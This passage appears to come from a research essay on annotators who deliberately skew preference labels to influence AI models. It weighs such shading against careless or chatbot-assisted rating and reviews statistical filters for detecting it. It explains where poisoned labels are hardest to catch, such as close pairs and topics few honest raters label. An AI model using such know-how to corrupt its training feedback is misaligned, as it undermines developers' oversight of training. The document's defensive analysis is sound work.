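Deliberately producing poor work with AI also counted. This is closer to shading, because the employee creates a false impression on purpose, but she is probably trying to convince her manager that the tool is useless. It is shading only if she believes the tool will learn from what she does and wants to change what it learns. By this definition, an employee who votes down good answers so that management will cancel the contract isn't shading either, even though she uses the feedback button dishonestly.

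Writer also had a commercial interest in the result, since it sells AI to businesses and can present employee resistance as a problem that better products and training would solve. The figure is some evidence that many employees resent their company's plans for AI, but it can't be used to estimate how many people give AI systems false feedback.

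## Careless and unstable answers as rival explanations

Few people admit to skewing the feedback they give an AI. Many more answer without reading the question, answer as a joke, ask a chatbot to answer for them, or change their minds from one day to the next. People in this second group aren't trying to steer a model, but the more odd labels they produce, the harder it is to infer anyone's motives from an odd label.

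### Survey respondents who said they drank bleach

In May 2020, 4 per cent of Americans surveyed by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention said they had drunk or gargled diluted bleach to protect themselves from Covid-19. Litman, Rosen and colleagues (2023), in *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?*, repeated the survey in June and July 2020 with 1,288 people recruited through the same online supplier, and again got 4 per cent.

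This time the survey included questions to catch inattentive respondents. About 12 per cent of the June sample claimed to know what "wuttlet" means, although it isn't a word, and 6 per cent said they had suffered a fatal heart attack. In total, 23 per cent of the June sample and 33 per cent of the July sample failed at least one check.

People who failed the checks made nearly all the alarming claims. In June, 38 per cent of those who failed a check said they had drunk or gargled bleach, soapy water or household cleaner, compared with 1.3 per cent of those who passed. In July, nobody who passed made such a claim, partly because the checks that month asked people to confirm the claim itself. Only one person maintained the claim through the follow-up questions, and that person reported weighing 1,900 pounds and described the cleaning method as "YXgyvuguhih".

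The research team included staff of CloudResearch, which has its own tool for screening online respondents and so had an interest in showing that screening matters. But the older studies that Litman and colleagues cite also suggest that it matters. In one, 4 per cent of people said they had used a drug the researchers had made up. In another, 253 American teenagers said they had used an artificial limb for more than a year, but interviewers could confirm only two of them, and many of the others were probably joking.

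Estimates of the share of people on online survey panels who give careless or joking answers range from 4 per cent to about 50 per cent, and the rate seems to have been unusually high in the early months of the pandemic. Annotators whom a vendor has trained and tested are probably more careful, but even a few per cent of careless or joking annotators would produce many strange labels.

Litman and colleagues distinguish random answers from a habit of saying yes. Random answers pull results towards the middle, so rare things look more common and common things look rarer. A habit of saying yes pushes all results towards "yes". If annotators were asked whether each chatbot answer was harmful, those who always clicked "yes" would produce the same labels as someone campaigning for a stricter filter.

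### Workers who hand the task to a chatbot

For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave 250 Americans a short survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025 and recorded their typing, copying and pasting. They suspected that under 10 per cent of Prolific participants, but over 80 per cent of those on Mechanical Turk, had used a chatbot for at least one written answer. All participants had an approval rating above 98 per cent on their platform, so a good record did not guarantee that people wrote their own answers.

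The groups had only about 50 people each, and the researchers could not confirm their suspicions. They also counted people who used a chatbot to tidy their grammar together with people who let it write everything. The earlier estimates they cite mostly fall between these extremes. One team estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of Mechanical Turk workers had used a language model to summarise a text, and in another study 34 per cent of online survey participants admitted using one.

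Politely asking people not to use AI may help. Xu and Malkin did this with another 50 people on Prolific and found no sign that anyone used it. When they disabled copy and paste on Mechanical Turk, the quality of the answers fell.

Annotators who choose between two chatbot answers have less to write than survey respondents do, but they may have to read two long answers, and a chatbot can do that for them too. Research that Xu and Malkin cite has found that language models give less varied and more positive survey answers than people, and lean towards certain political views. If 20 annotators pasted their gun-control comparisons into the same chatbot, their labels would agree with one another and share the chatbot's political lean. A developer might suspect an organised campaign even though the annotators only wanted to finish early.

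### The same answer, scored 10 and 100

People who do their own work may still give the same item different labels on different days. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for such cases in PRISM, a public collection of people's ratings of chatbot conversations. They found 44 in which one person's scores for identical answers to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale, and sorted them into four types.

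| Type | What happens | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but has to give a score | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | The rater misreads the answer or misunderstands the task | A reply that merely repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
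| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, though perhaps not a settled one | A reply agreeing with a statement about people who lead insurrections scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

The researchers chose these cases because the scores conflicted, so the table does not show that most ratings are non-attitudes. They also sorted the cases by judgement, relying heavily on what each conversation was about. For example, they classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar small talk as non-attitudes. Someone who scores a greeting 10 and later 100 may not have been paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inattention can't be the whole explanation, because people who passed attention checks were inconsistent too.

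It is harder to tell how common such inconsistency is. In the main results for PRISM, 20 per cent of similar pairs had scores at least 15 points apart, but in an appendix the figure is 55 per cent, with the same cut-off for similarity and far more pairs. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, the share was 36 per cent, but some of the paired prompts differed in meaning, so a careful rater could have scored them differently.

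A narrower comparison used three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that one researcher considered equivalent. A person's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other 71 per cent of the time and more than 30 points apart 17 per cent of the time. One person gave the maximum harm score to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls, and zero to the same request reworded. This person was evidently not pursuing a consistent aim, but a developer who saw only the zero might wonder whether they were trying to make the model more permissive.

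### What happens without the inconsistent raters

Most datasets do not ask people the same question twice. To measure inconsistency without repeats, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each person and theme

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of that person's ratings

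Variance measures how widely the ratings spread. If a rater's scores on privacy have a variance of 200 and random sets of her scores have an average variance of 400, her ratio is 0.5, which means she scores prompts about privacy more alike than prompts in general. A ratio near 1 means the theme makes no difference to how much her scores vary. Most people's ratios averaged below 1.

A rater's scores can vary widely within a theme without her contradicting herself. If she thinks some questions about privacy are innocent and others dangerous, her ratio will be high even if she would give every prompt the same score again next week. A rater who condemns every privacy question will have a low ratio.

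Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts, but that figure is hard to reconcile with the details in their appendix. For each prompt, they repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether it was harmful, with a score of 50 as the dividing line. Compared with draws from all raters, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The reported 18.6 per cent could match either 17 out of about 91 prompts or the combined count of 28 out of about 150. If there were 150 prompts, removing the less consistent half changed the verdict on only 11 per cent of them.

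Removing any half of the raters would probably have changed some verdicts, because a panel of five can easily split three to two either way on a close question. The result is good evidence that verdicts from small panels are unstable, but much weaker evidence that nearly a fifth of the verdicts were wrong.

The more consistent half of raters also rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and harm ratings was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters are more permissive, but random scoring could produce the same pattern. If careful raters give a set of prompts an average of 70, someone who scores half of them at random, averaging 50 on those, will average 60 overall without being more tolerant. In either case, a model trained on everyone's ratings learns a more permissive standard, even if no rater intended it.

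Politics, age, education and the other traits the researchers measured did little to explain who was inconsistent. Inconsistency is therefore unlikely to account for a gap between political groups, at least in these data.

### Choices that people do not recognise

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested for what psychologists call choice blindness, the failure to notice when someone swaps your choice for the opposite one. Fifty people on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After half of the comparisons, Wu showed them one answer on a new page, under the words "You selected this response as the better one", and asked for a reason. Four times per person, it was the answer that the person had rejected.

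Participants failed to object to 91 per cent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected. One person chose an answer that explained why people associate Lucifer with the planet Venus. When the page showed the other answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, they praised it as "specific and accurate".

The 91 per cent probably overstates how many swaps people missed. A swap counted as noticed only if the person mentioned it in the written reason, and some people may have noticed a swap without mentioning it. Forty per cent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, including people who described them only in a questionnaire afterwards.

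The swap also came after the choice, so the original label could have been sincere. The experiment suggests that people hold many of these preferences loosely, but it does not suggest that they reported them wrongly. Participants' low agreement with the dataset's existing labels is a more direct sign of noise. They agreed only 56 per cent of the time, when guessing would give about 50, though some of the disagreement may be sincere.

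People seem to keep better track of opinions that matter to them. In earlier research that Wu cites, people noticed between a third and a half of swaps involving their own moral attitudes. An annotator with strong feelings about gun control is therefore more likely than most to know which answer she chose and why.

### How many wrong labels a reward model can absorb

Wu also trained two reward models, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, on a public dataset of about 160,000 comparisons after reversing some of the labels at random. To see how well they had learned, Wu measured the average difference between each model's scores for the preferred and rejected answers in an unaltered test set.

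For the small model, that difference halved when about 16 per cent of the labels were wrong, and for the large one, when about 33 per cent were. But the small model's accuracy, the share of test pairs it ordered correctly, fell by less than one percentage point when 10 per cent of labels were reversed, and was still above 61 per cent when 30 per cent were.

The Bradley–Terry formula helps to explain why accuracy holds up. If people choose answer A with probability p, and a share e of all labels is then reversed at random, the new share of labels that favour A is

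p′ = e + (1 − 2e) × p

With p at 73 per cent and 30 per cent of labels reversed, A still wins 59 per cent of the time, and its lead in the reward model shrinks from 1 point to about 0.37. Random reversals can't put the worse answer ahead until they reach half of all labels, if there is enough data to average out chance.

Reversing the labels on the closest pairs did much more harm than reversing labels at random. Wu reversed every label on the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest difference in scores. The small model then disagreed with the model trained on clean data in 40 per cent of test pairs, compared with 20 per cent when Wu reversed the same number of labels at random. The disagreement rate was 23 per cent when Wu reversed the labels on the clearest pairs.

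Wu connects this result with choice blindness, because people are least sure of their preferences on close pairs. But Wu reversed every label, and a rater who guesses on a close pair will still pick the answer she prefers about half the time. A group of raters determined to shade their feedback would come closer to reversing every label than confused raters would, and close pairs are where they could most easily pass off shading as taste.

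### Wording, training and suggestions on the screen

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that changed people's labels while keeping their goal the same. The researchers taught everyone the scoring rules of a simple driving game, then asked them to compare pairs of short routes. A person could reasonably prefer either a route that had earned more points so far or one that showed better decisions and left the car closer to its goal.

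In one experiment, with about 40 people per group, the screen showed either the points each route had earned or how far it fell short of the best possible play. People's choices moved towards whichever figure they saw, although nobody had told them to use it. Training also got people to judge routes by one of these standards, with ten people per group. In a different game, only those trained to count points still judged more by their standard than untrained people did.

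The wording of the question mattered less. People who read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" put slightly more weight on points than people who read "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path reflected better decision-making made no clear difference. Each of these groups had only nine people, so one or two unusual participants could have produced this gap.

Suggestions from a language model had a much bigger effect in an experiment with 410 annotators, reported in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025). In the main part, annotators read 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccines, and decided which of 20 themes each excerpt mentioned. The researchers divided the annotators into groups, and five people in each group read each excerpt. Some groups also saw the themes GPT-4 had picked.

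Without suggestions, a majority of the five people chose 40 per cent of GPT-4's themes. With suggestions, a majority chose between 81 and 87 per cent, depending on how the screen displayed them. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI did not prevent this increase. All five agreed on 8 per cent of GPT-4's themes without suggestions and up to 38 per cent with them.

The annotators do not seem to have been rushing. Those who saw GPT-4's suggestions failed about as many comprehension checks as the others and spent longer on each excerpt, though partly because they had an extra question to answer. They may have found its reading of an ambiguous excerpt convincing. The majority found the theme "basing decisions on data" in 19 excerpts with suggestions, compared with 4 without them.

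GPT-4's suggestions thus moved the labels of whole groups of annotators in the same direction. One annotator shading her own labels could not have had as much influence. A developer who added suggestions or rewrote the guidelines between two batches might see the labels shift sharply even though the annotators' aims had not changed.

### A few shaders among many careless raters

Nobody has measured how many annotators shade their labels, but a hypothetical example shows why they would be hard to find. Suppose a quarter of annotators click at random on gun-control comparisons, roughly the share of Litman and colleagues' June sample who failed a check, and another 2 per cent always choose the pro-control answer to influence the model. About half of both groups' labels will match what the annotator thinks anyway. Random clicking therefore produces false labels in 12.5 per cent of comparisons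 and shading in 1 per cent, so about one false label in 14 is shaded. If just 5 per cent of annotators clicked at random, two in seven false labels would be shaded.

The shaded labels can still have more effect than the careless ones. Suppose honest opinion is evenly divided and annotators make 10,000 comparisons. Random clicks favour each side about equally, so the expected number of pro-control choices stays at 5,000, give or take about 50 by chance. The shaders raise it to 5,100. With a million comparisons, chance typically moves the total by about 500 and the shaders move it by 10,000. Collecting more labels therefore makes careless errors matter less but doesn't reduce the effect of shading.

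In this example, the pro-control answers win 51 per cent of the comparisons, so the reward model scores them only 0.04 points higher. That difference may be too small to notice in a chatbot's answers. A larger or more active group could have a visible effect, especially on a subject that few other annotators label.

Careless errors cancel out only when they are random. Annotators who always say yes, rely on the same chatbot or accept the same suggestions push labels in one direction, and PluriHarms shows that inconsistent scoring can too. A steady lean in the labels is therefore not evidence of shading, since far more people may be doing these things than shading. Discarding the less consistent half of annotators could even double the share of shaders, from 2 to 4 per cent, if all the shaders were in the half that remained.

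## Methods for telling deliberate mislabelling from honest labels

A developer who suspects that some labels are false can try to estimate how reliable each rater is. Statistical methods do this fairly well when raters are careless or consistently wrong about questions that have a right answer. They do much worse when a rater labels nearly everything honestly and shades her feedback on only one topic, such as gun control.

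### A table for every rater

Most of these methods build on a model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. In their model, each item has a true class, such as "harmful" or "harmless", which nobody observes directly. Each rater has a table of probabilities, called a confusion matrix, that gives her chance of choosing each label for items of each class. The model also assumes that raters make mistakes independently among items of the same class, so knowing that one rater mislabelled an item doesn't help predict whether another did.

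The raters in this table are invented. The last column shows how a "harmful" label changes the odds that the answer really is harmful.

| Rater | Says "harmful" when the answer is harmful | Says "harmful" when it is harmless | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 95% | 5% | Multiplies them by 19 |
| Biased towards "harmful" | 95% | 40% | Multiplies them by about 2.4 |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% | None |
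| Always says "harmful" | 100% | 100% | None |
| Reversed | 5% | 95% | Divides them by 19 |

The reversed rater is as useful as the careful one, because a developer who knows that the rater's labels are reversed can flip them. The two raters who don't read the answers provide no information.

To combine several labels, the developer multiplies the probabilities:

P(class k, given the labels) ∝ P(class k) × P(rater 1's label, given k) × P(rater 2's label, given k) × …

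Suppose half of all answers are harmful. The careful rater labels one answer harmless, while the biased rater and the random clicker label it harmful. A majority vote would label it harmful. Under the model, the odds of harm start at 1. The careful rater's label divides them by 19, the biased rater's multiplies them by about 2.4, and the random clicker's leaves them unchanged. The final odds are 0.125, or an 11 per cent chance that the answer is harmful.

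The developer doesn't know the tables in advance, so she has to estimate them together with the true classes. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, describe the procedure that Dawid and Skene used. It can start from a simple majority vote and then alternates between two steps:

1. Use the current tables to calculate the probability that each item belongs to each class.
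2. Use those probabilities to recount how often each rater gave each label to items of each class, and update the tables.

The developer stops when the figures settle down. They may settle on a poor solution, so the starting point matters.

Some simpler models use a single accuracy number for each rater, which requires less data but can't represent someone who errs mainly in one direction. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the full tables when errors are one-sided. Shading would normally be one-sided too, since a rater who wants a stricter filter has no reason to call harmful answers harmless.

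The developer also can't tell from the labels alone which class is which. If the developer swapped the names of the two classes and reversed every rater's table to match, the statistical model would fit the labels equally well. Users of the method therefore have to add outside information or an assumption about the raters. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the method to two language models that classified code comments. It started from 400 examples that people had labelled and used settings that assumed the two language models were usually right.

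A rater's table shows how she labels answers but not why. Someone who calls 40 per cent of harmless answers harmful may have strict standards, have a habit of saying yes, or be trying to make the filter stricter.

The model also gives each rater one table for all items, which can hide a rater who shades only some labels. Suppose a rater is right 95 per cent of the time on ordinary items but reverses her labels on political ones, which make up 4 per cent of items. Her overall accuracy is about 91 per cent, so she looks slightly less careful. The developer could estimate a separate table for political items, but if those items ask for opinions, they may have no true class to estimate. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that a clear, objective truth doesn't always exist.

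### Raters who work together

If several raters coordinate to give the same false labels, their mistakes are no longer independent. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) uses this dependence to look for such raters, by calculating how often each pair of raters agrees. If honest raters follow the Dawid and Skene model, their agreement rates fit a simple mathematical pattern, which a group of adversaries can break. The method sorts raters into two groups on that basis.

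The pattern of labels alone isn't enough for this method to identify which group is honest. The developer needs to know one trustworthy rater or assume that more than half are honest. Traganitis and Giannakis then combine the suspected adversaries' labels into one vote instead of discarding them, which limits the damage if the method has flagged the wrong people.

Sincere raters can break the pattern too, because people who share a political outlook tend to disagree with the majority on the same items, even if they have never spoken to each other.

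### Filtering out trolls

In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested filters on a task with a clearer answer, deciding whether a message is safe or offensive. They built a benchmark called SafetyMix from messages that crowdworkers had already labelled. They gave each imaginary user about ten messages and changed some of the labels to imitate different kinds of bad behaviour. Half the users were honest and half were what the researchers call trolls, although someone who always marks offensive text as safe might well have a consistent goal.

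The filters rely on cross-validation, which works like this:

1. Divide the training examples into several parts and set one part aside.
2. Train a classifier on the other parts, using the labels that users gave.
3. Have the classifier predict labels for the part set aside, and note where it disagrees with the users.
4. Repeat until every part has had its turn.
5. Remove suspicious labels and train the final classifier on the rest.

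A filter can assess each label separately or use the user's whole record. Removing users gets rid of persistent trolls but also discards their correct labels. The most successful filter removed users who disagreed with the classifier too often, then removed suspicious labels from the remaining users.

Another filter blended the two kinds of evidence into one score:

score = α × trust in this label + (1 − α) × average trust in the user's other labels

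Trust in a label is the probability that the classifier gives it. Suppose two users each mark a message as safe, and the classifier gives "safe" a 10 per cent chance. If α is one half, each label's score is the midpoint between its own trust and the average trust in that user's other labels. If that average is 0.9 for the first user and 0.3 for the second, their labels score 0.5 and 0.2. With a cut-off of 0.4, the filter would keep the first user's label and remove the second's.

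The table gives the final classifier's error rates for several kinds of troll. The trolls in the third column reversed 80 per cent of their labels.

| Filter | No trolls | Trolls reverse most labels | Trolls mark everything safe | Trolls send only unsafe text, marked safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 4% | 31% | 21% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 20% | 31% |
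| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 20% | 38% |
| Remove suspicious users, then labels | 5% | 12% | 10% | 28% |
| Blended score | 4% | 15% | 17% | 30% |
| Remove exactly the troll examples | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

Against trolls who reversed most of their labels, the best filter cut the classifier's error from 31 to 12 per cent, though only 54 per cent of the examples it removed came from trolls. When there were no trolls, most of the filters made the classifier slightly worse because they removed honest labels.

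The trolls in the last column were much harder to deal with. They sent only offensive text, worded so that a classifier would struggle to recognise it, and marked all of it safe. Ju and colleagues tried six filters, and five did worse than no filter at all. The researchers suggest that part of the problem was that nobody had labelled such messages correctly. A classifier trained on some of the trolls' labels would learn that these messages were safe, and so would not flag the other trolls' labels as wrong. The same could happen with chatbot answers on a subject that few honest raters label. A small, determined group could supply most of the examples, and the filter would then compare everyone's ratings with theirs.

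Ju and colleagues also tried two of their methods on 527 messages people had typed to BlenderBot 3. The method that used each person's other messages was better at finding messages that crowdworkers considered bad. But the test used people's messages rather than their ratings of the chatbot, so it doesn't show that the method can find false ratings. The trolls in SafetyMix were synthetic, and real people who shade their labels may be more selective.

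### When most raters are trolls

Cross-validation compares each user's labels with those of other users, so it may fail if most users are trolls. Ilagan (2023), in *Learning to love diligent trolls*, proposes having several users label each message and then fitting a latent class model. The model sorts the messages into two clusters and estimates how often each user says "safe" in each cluster. It resembles the Dawid and Skene model with two classes and doesn't need the text of the messages.

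Suppose a user labels as safe 91 per cent of the messages in cluster A and 14 per cent of those in cluster B. She is honest if cluster A contains the safe messages, and a troll if it contains the unsafe ones. The labels are consistent with both, so Ilagan assumes that the larger cluster is the safe one. This is reasonable for the replies of a decent chatbot, which should be safe more than half the time.

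Ilagan tested the method with simulated users. In each run, 5 of 50 users labelled each of 200 messages, and either half or 90 per cent of the users were trolls. If 90 per cent are trolls who reverse 95 per cent of their labels, and honest users make mistakes 5 per cent of the time, a randomly chosen label is correct only 14 per cent of the time. A majority of five would then be right for about 2 messages in 100. The latent class method was highly accurate in this situation. It classified most users as reversing their labels and in effect flipped those labels back.

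The latent class method did badly, sometimes worse than a majority vote, when 90 per cent of users were trolls who labelled nearly everything at random. Random labels, unlike reversed ones, contain no information. Ilagan lacked the computing power to compare the method directly with Ju and colleagues' filters, but estimates that the latent class method would require about five times as many labels from each user.

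The assumption about the larger cluster is hard to apply to political preference labels. If the two answers appear in random order, the better one will be on the left about half the time, so neither cluster should be larger. The developer could instead sort the pairs by whether the pro-control answer is better, but she has no neutral way of knowing how often it should be.

### Three dissenters or three shaders

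Suppose ten raters compare the same 100 pairs of chatbot answers. Ten of the pairs are political, and on each of these, seven raters choose answer A and three choose answer B. All ten raters agree on the other 90 pairs.

The three may think B is better, or they may think A is better but choose B to move the chatbot towards B's politics. The developer receives the same 1,000 labels in both cases.

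Bayes' rule shows why no clever analysis of these labels can help:

odds of shading after seeing the labels = odds before × P(labels, if they are shading) / P(labels, if they are sincere)

The two explanations predict the same labels, so the fraction equals 1 and the odds don't change. A developer who thought there was a 5 per cent chance of shading before seeing the labels should still think so. More labels of the same kind would not change the odds either, as long as the three kept to their pattern.

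The Dawid and Skene model would treat A as the true class on the political pairs and record the three as wrong on 10 per cent of all pairs. A filter that removed anyone who disagreed with the majority more than 5 per cent of the time would remove all three. One with a limit of 15 per cent would keep all three. Either choice is right in one case and wrong in the other:

| | The three sincerely prefer B | The three privately prefer A |
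|---|---|---|
| What the ten really think | 7 for A, 3 for B | 10 for A |
| Developer keeps everyone | 7 to 3, which is accurate | 7 to 3, which understates support for A |
| Developer removes the three | Unanimous for A, which erases a real minority | Unanimous for A, which is accurate |

A trusted rater's label would not show whether the other raters were honest. If she prefers A, other honest people may still prefer B. The majority might also be the ones shading, and the labels would look the same.

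Filters do remove sincere dissenters in practice. In *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025), Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues tested three common filtering methods on two datasets whose creators considered some participants spammers. In one, 123 people, 19 of them considered spammers, had each judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. In the other, 207 Mechanical Turk workers, 40 of them considered spammers, had answered questions about their experiences of the work.

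Honest participants made up 85 per cent of the first dataset and 81 per cent of the second, so a method that removed nobody would have that accuracy. No method beat this baseline in the second dataset. In the first, two methods did slightly better if they removed only the lowest-scoring few per cent. As the methods removed more people, the average ratings moved away from those of the honest participants. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5 per cent of participants.

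Most of the spammers' answers looked like everyone else's. The spammers who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, but two of the three methods work best against random answers. Someone who always gives the most common answer will often agree with the majority, possibly more often than a thoughtful person with unusual opinions.

These spammers were mostly people whom the datasets' creators suspected of not doing the task properly, and some may have been innocent. Fleisig and colleagues suggest using information beyond the labels, such as time spent on the task and test questions with known answers. That should help detect low effort, but a person who shades her labels can read carefully and answer every test question correctly.

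### Giving raters different instructions

To separate the three dissenters from three shaders, the developer needs something that would affect only one group. She could hire a larger pool of raters, randomly tell half of them that their labels will train a chatbot, and truthfully tell the rest that their labels will train nothing. Cen and colleagues showed in their music experiment that a randomised notice of this kind can change what people click.

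If 30 per cent of raters choose B in both groups, the B labels are probably sincere, but if 30 per cent choose it in the training group and nobody does in the other, they are probably shaded. Real results would be less clear-cut, and the groups might also differ because people take more care when their labels matter. The developer could check for this by including non-political pairs with a known right answer. If the training group is no more accurate on those but leans further towards B on the political pairs, greater care probably doesn't explain the difference.

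A researcher could also give all raters the same training notice but vary the aggregation rule she announces, for example by telling some that she will average their scores and others that she will use the median. Raters can pull an average towards the score they want by exaggerating, but they can't do this with a median. Strategic raters should therefore give more extreme scores in the first group, while sincere raters should score alike in both.

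The difference between the groups would probably understate misreporting, because some people give false answers even when they gain nothing by it, as most of Puppe and Rollmann's players did under the median. It would also miss anyone who doesn't understand the rules. In the example with seven and three raters, the announcement would have to change whether a rater gains anything by choosing B. Announcing that only the winner of each pair counts would remove the reason to exaggerate, but a rater who wants B to win would still choose it.

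Showing raters the same pair twice identifies unstable opinions, but it doesn't distinguish sincere dissenters from determined shaders, since both would repeat their answers. Repetition is more useful when combined with the notice. Each rater could see a pair once in a practice batch and once in a training batch, in random order. Other raters would see it twice in the same type of batch, to measure how often people change their minds anyway. If raters in the first group switch to B in the training batch more often than this ordinary rate can explain, some of them are probably shading. However, people may stick to their first answer out of habit or a wish to look consistent.

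Paying people for accuracy can help identify insincere answers when the truth is known, as it did in the surveys of partisans, but not when people compare pairs that call for a value judgement.

### A test for strategic peer grading

Developers can sometimes look for misreporting without changing the instructions, if they know exactly what each rater stands to gain. *Catch Me if I Can* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2020) presents a test for misreporting among students or researchers who rank one another's work. An honest reviewer's ranking should not depend on how good her own work is, whereas a strategic reviewer has to take that into account because she gains most by pushing down her closest rivals.

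For each reviewer, the test compares where her own work finished with where it would have finished on average if she had ranked the others at random. It adds up these differences across reviewers, then repeats the calculation many times with the authorship records shuffled, as if each reviewer had written somebody else's work. If reviewers' rankings help their own work more than they help the work assigned to them in nearly all the shuffles, some reviewers are probably acting strategically. Stelmakh and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the chance of a false alarm stays below a limit the user sets, such as 5 per cent.

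The researchers tried the method on 55 students from an artificial intelligence course at Carnegie Mellon University. Each student played one of 20 contestants, with a value from 1 to 20, and ranked four others. The researchers told the students to manipulate their rankings to improve their own position. In the first four rounds the opponents were honest computer players, and in the fifth they were other students.

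In the first round, about half of the students whose strategy the researchers could identify reversed the true order, which gains nothing on average. By the fourth round, 96 per cent had found a better method, which was to put their closest rivals last. For example, a player worth 10 would rank players worth 16, 12, 7 and 2 in the order 2, 16, 7, 12.

The test worked much better when the researchers also gave it honest rankings of the same contestants, which in a real course could come from an instructor:

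| How often the test detected manipulation | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With honest rankings for comparison | 61% | 57% | 87% | 100% | 9% |
| Without them | 17% | 2% | 16% | 1% | 8% |

Nearly every student was manipulating in every round, so the low figures are failures to detect it. The test looks for manipulation that succeeds. Without honest rankings, it measures success against the other players' false rankings, and a strategy designed to beat honest players may not work against those. Simulations suggest that the poor result in the fifth round was mostly due to which contestants each student happened to rank.

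The test applies to the whole group and doesn't identify individuals. It also assumes that reviewers' honest tastes are unrelated to their own work and that the organisers assign work at random. The assumption about tastes would fail in politics. If a developer tested whether reviewers favour answers that help their own party, instead of their own work, sincere partisans would fail the test because they honestly prefer those answers. The test would be better suited to AI company employees who rate their own company's models, but they might sincerely prefer the style they helped to create.

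### How many raters an experiment needs

A randomised notice avoids that problem, but it takes a lot of people to detect a small group of shaders. Suppose that raters are evenly split between two answers, and that 5 per cent of them always choose A when they think their labels will train a model. The share choosing A becomes

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525

The experiment has to distinguish 52.5 per cent in the training group from 50 per cent in the other. Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, counting differences in either direction. If each person gives one label, the number needed in each group is

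n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power. With p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.525, n is about 6,270 raters in each group, so the experiment needs about 12,540, nearly twice as many as labelled Wang and colleagues' whole collection.

The number falls quickly if more people shade their labels:

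| Raters who always choose A | Share choosing A | Raters needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.5% | About 157,000 |
| 5% | 52.5% | About 6,270 |
| 10% | 55% | About 1,560 |
| 20% | 60% | About 385 |

Asking each person for more labels helps less when honest raters have consistent preferences. Suppose everyone labels 20 similar pairs. If honest raters have no preference and choose at random, their choices average out, and about 455 people in each group are enough. But if half the honest raters always choose A and the other half always choose B, the extra labels add no information, and the experiment still needs 6,270 people in each group. Opinions on gun control are probably closer to the second case.

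Other complications increase the number of people needed. If a third of the shaders doubt that their labels will be kept out of training, they will shade them in either group. The difference then shrinks to about 1.7 points, and each group needs about 14,100 people. If people shade in both directions, the effects can cancel out, and the developer would in effect need a separate experiment for each political side.

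Comparing each rater with herself takes fewer people. Suppose everyone judges the same pair in a practice batch and again in a training batch. If honest raters never changed their minds, about 320 people would be enough, because only shaders would switch, and always towards A. If 20 per cent of honest raters switched at random, the number would rise to about 2,700. Both figures assume that shaders answer honestly in the practice batch.

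Even a successful experiment with two separate groups would give the developer only the rate of false labels. In the example, she would know that about one rater in 40 had given a false label on that pair, since half of the 5 per cent who always choose A would have chosen it anyway. But she could not distinguish those labels from the ones given by raters who sincerely preferred A.
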